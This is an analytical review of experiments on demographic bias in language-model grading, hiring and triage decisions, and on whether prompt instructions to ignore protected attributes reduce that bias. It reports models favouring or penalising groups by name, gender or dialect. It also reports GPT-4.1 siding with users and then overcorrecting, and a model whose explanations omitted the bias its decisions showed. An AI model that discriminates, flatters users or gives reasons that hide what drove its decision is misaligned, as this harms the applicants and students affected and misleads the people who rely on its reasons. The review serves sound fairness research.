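A stronger cue produced clearer differences in some models. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, told six models that an essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. They turned the feedback into embeddings and measured the distances between them. The gender cues made a significant difference for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. When they resubmitted 300 essays unchanged, the feedback differed only negligibly between rounds, so randomness is unlikely to explain the effect of the cues.

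It is harder to judge how much the difference would matter to a student, because an embedding can change when the advice changes or just because one comment says "Emily" and another says "John". The researchers also read samples of the feedback and report that male cues brought more suggestions like "you could explore", while female cues brought more commands like "you must".

In their other experiment, the researchers left the student's identity out of the prompt and swapped gendered words inside the essays, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboys" became "cowgirls". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models, while the reverse change had no reliable effect. However, those words often describe people in the essay rather than its author, as when a boy writes about his mother.

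### What a model can infer from the writing

A model may still be able to guess a writer's demographics from an essay with the name removed. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 5,592 school essays on six topics and asked it to infer each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native English speaker. GPT-4o could also answer "uncertain", which it did about 92 percent of the time for gender. When it did guess a gender, it was usually right.

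GPT-4o guessed the language background of almost every writer and was right 82 percent of the time, averaged across topics. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, because about 90 percent of the writers were native speakers. The most convincing evidence that GPT-4o can infer language background comes from the essays on distance learning, where it was right 86 percent of the time and only 75 percent of the writers were native speakers.

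In separate sessions, GPT-4o scored the same essays from 1 to 6, and Yang and colleagues compared its scores with those of trained human raters. Among writers whose language background GPT-4o had identified correctly, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. For the other writers, they differed by 0.04 points less for non-native speakers. Across all the essays, GPT-4o's ability to recognize non-native writers predicted larger scoring errors for them. This relationship was significant in the same direction for three of the six topics, significant in the opposite direction for one, and not significant for two. There was no comparable pattern for gender.

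This establishes only a predictive relationship. The essays that are easiest to recognize as non-native probably contain the most unusual grammar, which could make them harder to score even for a model that inferred nothing about the writer. The 0.21 points also measure only the size of the errors, so the scores could be too generous or too harsh.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained to score essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within the same band, the model scored writers of four European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than writers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, on a scale that goes up to 5. Of the essays that humans rated low, the model placed 52 percent of those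 by the European group in a higher band, compared with 34 percent of those by the East Asian group.

The model saw no names or nationalities, so the gap came from something in the writing. But the high band covers human scores from 4.0 to 5.0, and the European writers may have earned higher marks by being nearer the top of it. Gayed does not establish whether the gap reflects bias or better writing. An exercise at the testing organization ETS, described by The Hechinger Report, has a related limitation. Researchers compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on more than 13,000 essays and found that it penalized Asian American students more than other groups, but the students in each group had written different essays.

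A model could also disadvantage second-language writers without inferring anything about them. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that models often score grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters do. Telling a model to ignore nationality would not change that, though telling it to ignore grammar might.

### Telling a model to ignore style

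Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tried such an instruction in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 essay prompts, all in standard academic English. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one imitating a non-native speaker's phrasing, while trying to keep the content the same. One informal mathematics answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the 60 originals and 180 altered answers from 1 to 10.

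Every prompt contained two ignore instructions. One was "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style." The other added "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English." The essays lost marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama | Average loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

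All six losses are statistically significant. In mathematics, the only significant loss was 0.40 points, when Qwen graded answers with non-native phrasing. No version of the programming answers lost more than 0.15 points on average.

Twenty essays per condition is a small sample, but the largest penalties are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama took about two points off nearly every informal essay, and a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from roughly 1.7 to 2.1 points. The small sample is a bigger problem for results that show no significant penalty. For informal mathematics answers, Llama's average penalty was 0.35 points. The same calculation gives an interval from about −0.3 to 1.0, so the data are compatible with a penalty of nearly a full point.

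Another reason to be careful about mathematics is that both models gave almost every answer close to full marks, and their marks had essentially no correlation with the researchers' own. The models may have been fair about style, or they may have barely distinguished between the answers.

Style is hard to separate from content in essays. An equation is still correct when the text around it is in slang, but rewriting an argument casually can make it less precise, and essay graders should reward precision. Jadhav and colleagues wrote both versions of the essays and set the reference marks themselves. The case against the models would be much stronger if independent teachers had marked both versions for content alone and found no difference. However, a general preference for formal writing doesn't excuse the models, because the prompt prohibited it.

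Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompt-based debiasing failed, and suggest that the bias lies too deep in the models for a prompt to override. Their data support a narrower claim that a penalty remained while the instructions were in place. If Llama would have taken 3.5 points off the informal essays without the instructions, then the instructions removed almost half of the penalty. If it would have taken off 1 point, they increased it. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to grade the same 240 answers again without the two lines of instructions.

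## Adding the instruction and measuring the change in decisions

The comparison missing from Jadhav and colleagues' study is easy to run. A tester submits a set of matched pairs under the ordinary prompt, then submits the same pairs with only the ignore instruction added to the prompt. The effect of the instruction is the gap between groups with the instruction minus the gap without it.

Suppose a tester does this with 1,000 pairs and gets these counts:

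| | Only White name passes | Only Black name passes | Gap (points) | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the instruction** | 30 | 70 | −4.0 | 10.0% |
| **With the instruction** | 37 | 53 | −1.6 | 9.0% |

A negative gap means that the model favored the Black names. The instruction moved the gap from −4.0 to −1.6 points, a change of +2.4 points that removed 60 percent of it. The number of discordant pairs, meaning applications for which the name decided the outcome, fell only from 100 to 90.

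There is a trap in these numbers. McNemar's statistic is (40 − 1)² / 100 = 15.2 in the first run, far above the usual cutoff of 3.84, and (16 − 1)² / 90 = 2.5 in the second, which is below it. The gap was significant and now it isn't, so it is tempting to say that the instruction worked. But the tester hasn't yet tested the change itself. The standard error of each gap is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*,

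or about 0.99 points without the instruction and 0.95 with it. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the standard error of the change is √(0.99² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.37 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from −0.3 to 5.1. The instruction may have done nothing, or it may have removed the whole gap. (Both runs use the same applications, so a tester should really calculate the change for each application and average those changes, which often gives a narrower interval.)

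The tester should also record the overall pass rate in both runs, because an instruction can make a model more lenient or stricter with everyone. A third run, with a neutral sentence of similar length in place of the instruction, would show how much adding unrelated text changes the gap.

### What different wordings ask for

Testers have tried at least five kinds of wording for the instruction. The examples below come from experiments in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026).

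| Kind of instruction | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Legal warning | "Remember, it's illegal to discriminate against applicants based on gender, race, or pregnancy." | Karvonen and Marks |
| Plea not to discriminate | It is "really really important to us" that demographic characteristics not influence the decision | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Order to ignore | "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" | Hoffstedde and colleagues |
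| Request to imagine not knowing | Decide as you would "if shown such a redacted profile" | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Fairness checklist | "Always double-check your assessment for hidden assumptions." | Karvonen and Marks |

These wordings set different standards. A model can satisfy the legal warning by treating all groups alike, however lenient or strict it is, but to satisfy the request to imagine a redacted profile, it has to reproduce its blinded baseline. A model might also take "discriminate" in the legal warning to mean only discrimination against women and minorities, in which case the warning wouldn't address a bias in their favor. Karvonen and Marks's version of the plea explicitly prohibits favoring historically disadvantaged groups as well.

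The checklist tells the model that if an applicant lacks a requirement, it should consider whether the requirement is an arbitrary filter that might disproportionately exclude a protected group. This is much closer to the law's concern with disparate impact than to an instruction to ignore race, and a model could reasonably respond by relaxing its standards. In Karvonen and Marks's simplest setting, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 92 percent of applications under the checklist and 79 to 84 percent under their other three instructions.

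### The early evidence that instructions work

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran the most thorough early test. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting a person, such as job offers, mortgages, parole and work visas. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, making 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes". In another version, they replaced the race and gender labels with names.

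The discrimination score compares groups by converting each probability *p* of a "yes" to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtracting the log odds for a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50 percent chance of a "yes", someone with a score of +1 would have a 73 percent chance. The score uses log odds because differences between probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent are small, which can hide a preference.

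Without an instruction, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. The effects of race and gender were much smaller when the model had to infer them from names. The researchers then added various sentences to the end of the questions. The legal warning and the request to imagine a redacted profile worked best, lowering the average score to about 0.15. Effects varied in size for the other wordings, which included pleas that used "really" one, two or four times.

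A score of 0.15 is small, but it would still raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 53.7 percent and a 90 percent chance to 91.3 percent. Whether the remaining effect matters to an employer depends on how many applicants are near the cutoff.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the instructions had distorted the decisions. Under the two best wordings, the answers had a correlation of about 92 percent with the original ones, so the model didn't remove the gap by giving everyone the same answer. But a correlation stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so it can't show whether the model became more lenient toward everyone. The original answers were also made with the attributes visible, so a high correlation with them doesn't show that the new answers match what the model would decide if the attributes were hidden.

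Another of their results supports running a control with a neutral sentence. When they rewrote the questions in different styles without adding anti-bias wording, the scores varied about as much as they did across the instructions. Emotional language made the score larger and a formal bulleted list made it smaller, though the direction of the bias stayed broadly the same. So part of an instruction's effect on a gap could come from a change in tone or format, but that seems unlikely to explain why some wordings removed most of the bias.

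Tamkin and colleagues compare their results with an earlier 2023 experiment by Ganguli and others, in which language models decided on admission to a law school course. Those models discriminated against protected groups, and similar prompts largely eliminated the discrimination. Since Claude 2.0 mostly favored protected groups on race and gender, instructions appear to have reduced bias in both directions. Both experiments used short, artificial decisions, and the models are now several generations old.

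### A statement that worked for pregnancy and failed for politics

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) took 334 real, anonymized résumés from people in information technology, teaching and construction, and added names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Some versions also mentioned a pregnancy, parental leave or volunteer work for a political party. They asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude whether each résumé suited a job category.

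None of the three models showed a detectable race or gender gap, even without an instruction. Later researchers have nonetheless cited the work as evidence that prompts can remove such gaps. Karvonen and Marks, for example, cite the workshop version, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2023), whose abstract also describes the models as robust across race and gender.

Claude did have large gaps on pregnancy and politics, and the researchers measured them with and without an added instruction, a statement that the company was an Equal Opportunity Employer. The table shows how much less often Claude accepted suitable résumés from pregnant women than from other women, and the size of its gap between supporters of the two US parties. In the main experiment, the political gap favored Democrats.

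| Claude's gap, in percentage points | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, without the statement | 28 | 30 | 45 |
| Pregnancy, with the statement | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Politics, without the statement | 47 | 39 | 34 |
| Politics, with the statement | 48 | 40 | 34 |

This is the clearest early evidence that a single sentence can remove a large bias from a model but leave another unchanged. The most likely explanation is that equal opportunity statements usually cover legally protected categories. US federal law prohibits discrimination over pregnancy, but it doesn't generally protect private employees' political affiliation. If Claude took the statement to refer to the legally protected categories, it followed the statement fairly well. A deployer should therefore name the attribute the model should disregard.

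The table covers only résumés that belonged to the job category. When Claude judged résumés from other fields, pregnancy still made a difference of 7 to 19 points even with the statement. The statement also barely reduced the parental leave gap in construction, from 15 to 14 points among suitable résumés.

Gaebler and colleagues got a less encouraging result from their audit of real teaching applications. They added a sentence telling GPT-3.5 to follow the anti-discrimination protections in the EEOC's guidelines, and the general pattern of higher ratings for women and minority applicants persisted. They tested the instruction on only this model, which they chose because its gaps were about average. Citing official guidance was not enough to remove the pattern, though it may have reduced it.

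### Adding a company to the prompt

By 2025, there was reasonable evidence that instructions could work in short, simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks tested whether they would still work in a prompt more like one an employer might write. They took real IT résumés from the same collection that Veldanda and colleagues used and gave each one names and pronouns signaling a Black or White man or woman. They then asked the model whether to interview the applicant.

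They tested four instructions separately: the legal warning, the plea, the checklist, and a three-paragraph statement of principles about fairness in hiring. To make the prompt more realistic, they added a company's name, job locations, and a description of its culture copied from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model that the job was highly competitive and to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

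With the simple prompt, the race gap in the yes-or-no test averaged 2 points or less for each of the seven models, but GPT-4o favored women by an average of 3.8 points. After the researchers added Meta's company details, every model favored Black candidates. The race gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2.0 to 11.6 points, and the gap reached almost 15 points for one combination of model and instruction. Women also gained, though usually by less.

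Meta's careers page included language about hiring people from varied backgrounds, which could have encouraged the models to favor some groups. When Karvonen and Marks removed those passages and retested three commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Meta's diversity language alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

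The same thing happened when a college, rather than a name, signaled race. The researchers removed names and added membership in an alumni network, either for a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or for Georgetown or Emory. With Meta's details and the anti-bias instructions in the prompt, Mistral favored the Howard and Morehouse alumni by an average of 7.6 points. A college also signals prestige and location, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, so race may not explain the whole difference.

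### Why reasoning helped and selectivity hurt

In another version of the test, the three commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. The table shows the average race gap over the four instructions, with the share of applications that passed in brackets. A negative gap means the decisions favored Black candidates.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
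| Simple, yes or no | −1.1 (84%) | −0.5 (80%) | −1.1 (75%) |
| Meta details, yes or no | −8.9 (68%) | −8.4 (49%) | −6.6 (59%) |
| Meta details, reasoning first | −2.4 (84%) | −0.1 (87%) | −3.8 (80%) |
| Meta details, reasoning first, top 10 percent only | −7.8 (62%) | −7.3 (47%) | −4.6 (20%) |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the bias and that the demand for selectivity brought it back. That fits Gemini, but GPT-4o's gap only shrank, and it grew by less than a point when the researchers added selectivity. The Claude column covers two models because Claude 4 Sonnet, which took the yes-or-no tests, rejected nearly everyone when told to accept only the top 10 percent. The last two rows are therefore for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a milder demand for selectivity, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 39 percent of applicants and favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points,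 although its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

The higher pass rate may partly explain why the gap was smaller with reasoning. When a model passes almost everyone, few applicants are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. If a preference shifts the log odds of passing by a small amount *s*, and a share *p* of applicants pass, the gap is roughly *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*). GPT-4o's gap of 6.6 points at a pass rate of 59 percent implies that *s* is about 0.27. At a pass rate of 80 percent, the same preference would produce a gap of about 4.4 points, and the actual gap was 3.8. Most of the improvement from reasoning could therefore come from the model passing more applicants.

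This explanation doesn't work for Gemini. The same calculation predicts a gap of 3.8 points when Gemini reasoned first, but the actual gap was 0.1, so reasoning seems to have reduced the preference itself. Leniency can't fully explain the effect of the company details either. Under the checklist with Meta's details in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 82 percent of applicants, close to its average in the simple prompt, and still favored Black candidates by 7.5 points.

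Employers normally need screening to be selective, since a tool that passes 85 percent of applicants saves little work. But the instructions appeared to succeed mostly in settings where the models passed that many. When few applicants pass, a modest gap in percentage points can also be large in relative terms. Under the checklist and the demand for selectivity, GPT-4o passed 12.6 percent of the Black-named applications and 6.3 percent of the White-named ones.

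### No one measured the realistic prompt without an instruction

All of Karvonen and Marks's published results, with both the simple and the realistic prompt, come from prompts that contained one of the four instructions. The gaps might have been larger or smaller without the instructions, and the same is true of Jadhav and colleagues' grading study. Karvonen and Marks describe their results as showing that instructions fail in realistic settings. The large gaps that remained show that the instructions were insufficient, but they can't show that the instructions had no effect.

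The same problem affects the simple prompt. The near-zero gaps there could mean that the instructions worked, or that the models were already neutral, as Veldanda and colleagues found for older models. If the models were already neutral, the company details created a bias that the instructions failed to prevent, rather than undoing instructions that had been working. This difference matters for judging whether instructions have any effect, though an employer might not care about it.

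The four instructions can at least be compared with one another. Averaged over all seven models in the yes-or-no test with Meta's details, the race gap in favor of Black candidates was 6.4 points under the plea, 7.0 under the checklist, 7.7 under the legal warning and 8.4 under the long statement of principles. These averages are close, but the results for individual models are not:

| Race gap with Meta details, yes or no | Legal warning | Plea | Checklist | Statement of principles |
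|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −14.4 | −4.1 | −14.9 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.3 | −7.1 | −9.6 | −8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6.2 | −10.8 | −5.4 | −11.3 |

A different wording worked best for each model. On the same résumés, Mistral's gap was about 10 points smaller under the plea than under the legal warning, which suggests that wording can change a gap considerably. Some of the variation must be due to chance, because each figure comes from fewer than 250 pairs. The results also suggest that the models didn't simply misunderstand which direction of bias to avoid. The plea and the statement of principles both prohibit favoring disadvantaged groups, but they worked no better than the other two wordings for GPT-4o or Gemini.

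Karvonen and Marks's four wordings did not include the request to imagine a redacted profile, which was one of the two best in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment. They took only the plea from that work. They also put the instruction before the company description and the résumé, whereas Tamkin and colleagues put theirs at the end. A realistic test of the redacted-profile request, placed at the end, could turn out differently.

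Another objection is that the prompts were not very realistic. They included a lot about Meta's values but described the job only as a mid-level IT role. Real postings list duties and requirements, which would give a model more relevant information to base its decision on. Karvonen and Marks list the lack of detailed job descriptions among their limitations. When a reader raised the point, Karvonen called it fair and explained that the résumés covered such a wide range of skills and experience that most applicants would have been a poor match for any specific job. That is a sensible reason for the design, but a detailed posting might still shrink the gaps. Until someone tests this, the 12-point figure is best read as evidence that context can produce a large gap despite an instruction, not as an estimate of the gap at a typical company.

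### A comparison with newer models

The closest thing to a replication on a model from 2026 includes the missing condition. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four older models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé twelve male and twelve female first names, all with the surname Sato, and had the models score the applicant from 1 to 10 for jobs at a fictional company. The entire prompt was in Japanese. One version told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. Another version omitted this instruction.

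Women scored 0.162 points higher than men without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it. In the main statistical model, the instruction changed the gap by −0.023 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.068 to +0.021. The researchers conclude that the instruction did not meaningfully reduce the gap.

The interval supports a slightly weaker claim. It ranges from a reduction of about 40 percent in the gap to a slight increase. The data do show that the instruction didn't eliminate the bias, at least for this wording and on average. That is a serious failure for such an explicit instruction, especially since the names caused nearly all of the effect. When the researchers replaced them with a placeholder, the difference almost disappeared.

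The measured change also varied between models. Hoffstedde and colleagues report each model's gap as a standardized effect, the average difference between the female and male versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. With the instruction, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o, from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.15 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3, but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The confidence intervals overlap for all four models, so the instruction may have helped some and not others, or the differences may be noise. The researchers ran each condition once and tried only one wording, and they note that another wording might work better.

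The newest models may have hardly any gap for an instruction to reduce. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had almost no race or gender gap in Gao and colleagues' audit. An instruction could still widen such a gap, but a tester would have to look for improvement in the discordant pairs instead, using repeated runs to separate the effect of the names from noise.

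## Comparing the instructed model with one that never saw the attribute

An instruction to ignore a protected attribute can shrink the gap between two groups without reducing the number of individual decisions that depend on the attribute. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients from 1 to 5, using 9,346 descriptions based on hospital records, each in a male and a female version. With the ordinary prompt, the shares of men and women who received one of the two most urgent ratings from Google's Gemini-3-Flash differed by 2.1 percentage points. The difference fell to 0.6 points when the researchers added an instruction that included the sentence "Do NOT let patient demographics influence your clinical judgment". But both with and without the instruction, 11.7 percent of patients got a different rating when their name and gender changed.

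When the researchers removed the name, age and gender, that share fell to 0.5 percent. The two versions of each description were then identical, so the 0.5 percent is random variation. Nearly all of the 11.7 percent therefore very probably came from the name and gender. Gender can be medically relevant, so a hospital might defend some of those differences, but the instruction ruled them out.

A tester can detect this failure by counting discordant pairs, but also needs the blinded baseline to detect whether the instruction makes the model harsher or more lenient with everyone.

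### Running the same case blind

Once a person has seen a fact, nobody can observe what they would have decided without it, so Mazor and colleagues could only compare pretend games with separate games played for real. But a tester can get the same language model's decisions both with and without the fact, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change between requests.

The redacted file has to match the original in everything except the protected attribute. Christian and Mazor wanted to reuse the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' experiment but found that they did not meet this standard. Of 1,890 sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, 1,729 also differed in other wording. A 60-year-old military recruit was "young" in some versions and "elderly" in others. In two scenarios, "yes" was actually the bad outcome for the person. These faults cast some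 doubt on the scores that Tamkin and colleagues reported.

Christian and Mazor dropped five scenarios and turned the other 65 into fixed templates in which only race, gender, and the matching pronouns and verb forms varied. Eight combinations of race and gender gave them 520 prompts. They also made a redacted version of each scenario that left out race and gender and called the person "they".

Even careful redaction can have side effects. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, the average scores from four models hardly changed, but GPT-4o refused to answer 42 percent of the requests. A model might also take "they" as a sign that the person is non-binary, so Christian and Mazor's baseline might not be completely blind to gender.

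### Measuring the distance

Christian and Mazor recorded how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" and converted the two probabilities to log odds, as Tamkin and colleagues had done:

*L* = ln(P(yes) / P(no)).

When the log odds are 0, the two answers are equally likely. Log odds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of about 73, 88, 98 and 99.97 percent, and negative values mean that "no" is more likely.

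Let *L*ᵢ be the log odds for prompt *i* when the attribute is visible, and *B*ᵢ the log odds for the redacted version of the same scenario. For *n* prompts, the distance from blind is

*D* = (|*L*₁ − *B*₁| + |*L*₂ − *B*₂| + … + |*L*ₙ − *B*ₙ|) / *n*.

The distance is 0 only if the model answers every prompt exactly as it would have without seeing the attribute. Because the formula uses absolute values, a shift toward "yes" in one scenario can't cancel a shift toward "no" in another.

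Random variation can't cancel out either, so a model that ignored the attribute perfectly could still have a distance above zero. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that identical redacted prompts received the same score only 83 percent of the time, even at temperature zero. A tester should therefore run the redacted files twice and measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. Christian and Mazor dealt with this variation by running one model in a fully deterministic mode and averaging 50 calls per prompt for the other.

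A made-up example shows how the gap can fall while the distance grows. A model judges a redacted version of one application and two versions with different names. The table gives the log odds of a pass, with the probability in brackets.

| | Redacted | White-coded name | Black-coded name | Gap | Distance from blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the instruction** | +1.0 (73%) | +0.5 (62%) | +1.5 (82%) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
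| **With the instruction** | not run | −1.1 (25%) | −0.9 (29%) | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The instruction removes 80 percent of the gap between the two names, but it quadruples the distance from the result when the model doesn't see a name. If applicants pass whenever the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no", this applicant would pass with the name hidden, and under either name without the instruction, but would fail under both names with it. A tester who measured only the gap would miss this and call the instruction a success.

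### The instructions moved answers away from the baseline

Christian and Mazor found this pattern in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One of their instructions was "Do not discriminate based on race or gender." Another told the model to "IGNORE all gender and race information", and a third asked what it would have decided "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person". The instructions partly reduced the group gaps. The distance from blind went the other way:

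| Distance from blind, in log odds | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Ignore" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The third wording, which comes closest to describing the blinded baseline, produced the answers furthest from that baseline. Tamkin and colleagues had success with a similar request, but they measured differences between groups. The two results are consistent because a wording that shifts every group's answers in the same direction can do well on that measure.

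*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) adapted Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Its best instruction combined equality rules, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance, and it reduced the largest difference between groups by about 27 percent on average. Like the earlier study, it compared the new answers only with the original ones, not with answers given when the attribute was withheld.

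In some of Christian and Mazor's scenarios, the instruction switched which group the model favored, which is consistent with overcorrection. A second experiment with the same models shows overcorrection more clearly. The researchers presented both sides of 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about cleaning, and varied which side was the user's. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 points of log odds higher when the position was the user's. When told not to be biased in the user's favor, the model leaned against the user by 5.94 points. The other two instructions, to ignore which side was the user's and to answer as if it didn't know, left a smaller bias toward the user. Qwen favored the user by more than 11 points under every instruction.

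An average across cases would hide some of this. Even without an instruction, GPT-4.1 sided against the user in a minority of the disputes.

### Redacting the file in the same conversation

Christian and Mazor also tried to get the model to forget the race and gender in a scenario. They showed it the full text and asked it to rewrite the scenario without them. Because the model's own rewrite might have left something in, they inserted the correct redacted version into the conversation as though the model had written it. They then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to answer from the redacted text alone.

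This gives the model the exact text it would receive in a blind run, but the answers still did not reliably match the blinded baseline, probably because a model processes the whole conversation each time it answers. Its input still included the original scenario, along with a request to disregard it. Similarly, when a recruiter pastes a résumé into a chat and then asks the model to strip out the name, the name remains in the model's input.

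The models did come much closer to the baseline when Christian and Mazor gave them the answer from a copy of themselves that had not seen the attribute, and they mostly adopted that answer.

### The instruction should also run on the redacted file

The distances could also be larger because an added sentence might make a model stricter, more lenient or more confident about every case, including cases that contain no information about race. The distance from blind would then grow even if the model ignored race completely.

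In the example above, the tester can fill in the missing cell by adding the instruction to the redacted application. If the log odds are then −1.0, the log odds under each name differ from that by only 0.1, so the model is ignoring the name almost completely and the instruction has just made it stricter. If they are +1.0, the instruction has no effect on an application without a name, and the model becomes stricter only when there is a name to ignore.

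In symbols, let *L*′ be the answer with the attribute and the instruction, and *B*′ the answer to the redacted file with the instruction. Then

*L*′ − *B* = (*L*′ − *B*′) + (*B*′ − *B*).

The first bracket is the attribute's remaining influence, and the second is the effect of the instruction when there is nothing to ignore. The published distances combine the two. Christian and Mazor don't describe running the instructions on the redacted scenarios, which would have needed only 65 more prompts per instruction.

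How much this matters depends on the instruction's wording. With "if you didn't know", the task is to reproduce the blinded decision, so a model that doesn't match the ordinary baseline has failed, whatever the cause. The "ignore" wording doesn't rule out an overall shift, so the rises from 1.34 to 2.49 and from 3.85 to 4.64 are weaker evidence than they appear that the models failed to ignore the attribute.

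Christian and Mazor supplied the opening words of Qwen's answers and changed them to suit each instruction. One opening included the phrase "and ignoring gender and race". Some of the shift in Qwen's results could come from those words. However, GPT-4.1's distance also rose, and its answers had no supplied opening.

Other experiments confirm that wording alone can move a model's answers. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), paraphrasing the prompt changed average ratings of 5,280 items by 0.04 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The differences between experimental conditions were considerably more stable. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a similar test on anonymized résumés that still contained cultural clues. The researchers replaced a request to use the full range of scores with the sentence "Identical candidates should receive identical scores." This changed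 the spread of the scores but barely changed which groups did best and worst. Because wording can have such effects, a tester can't assume that *B*′ equals *B*, though neither result shows that wording explains Christian and Mazor's much larger shifts.

The missing run also makes Young and Matthews' results for other models harder to interpret. With their instruction, the share of patients whose rating changed with gender rose from 12.7 to 34.3 percent for Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9 to 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1-Nano. They suggest that the instruction drew the models' attention to demographics. But Mistral also gave different ratings to 13.5 percent of the blinded pairs, whose texts should have been identical, so its original 12.7 percent may have been all noise. The instruction might have made its ratings more erratic in general rather than more responsive to gender. Young and Matthews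 can't tell which, because they never combined the instruction with the redacted descriptions.

A forecasting study comes closer to the right design. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and asked them to predict later events. The models had probably learned the outcomes of 201 of these events in training, while the outcomes of the other 276 came too late for any of them to know. Every question included the same instruction, so a general effect of the wording should have appeared in both sets.

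If the models could act as though they didn't know an outcome, they should have predicted both sets about equally well. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics.

The two sets contained different questions, so the unknown outcomes could have been harder to predict. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. The average squared error was 0.136 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, and 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. The two models did about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither could have known, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main explanation.

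This is good evidence that models can fail to set aside what they know, even after allowing for the wording of the instruction. It is less direct evidence about hiring, because an election result learned in training may be harder or easier to set aside than a name in a prompt.

### Large shifts may not change decisions

A distance in log odds doesn't measure how many people would get a different decision. A move from +1 to −1 changes GPT-4.1's answer from "yes" to "no", while a move from +4 to +12 is four times as large and leaves the answer at "yes". An average distance of 9.24 could therefore mean that the instruction reversed many decisions, or that it mostly made confident answers more confident.

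Confident answers are common in these scenarios. In Huijzer and Chen's English prompts that stated the person's background, GPT-4o's average probability of "yes" fell between 5 and 95 percent for only 18 of the 70 scenarios. Outside that range, the log odds have to move by about 3 or more to reverse a typical answer. The difference between the most and least favored backgrounds was 2.6 percentage points across all 70 scenarios, but 10.2 points in the 18 less certain ones. GPT-4.1 may behave differently, but its average distance of 3.85 without any instruction suggests that it also gives extreme answers.

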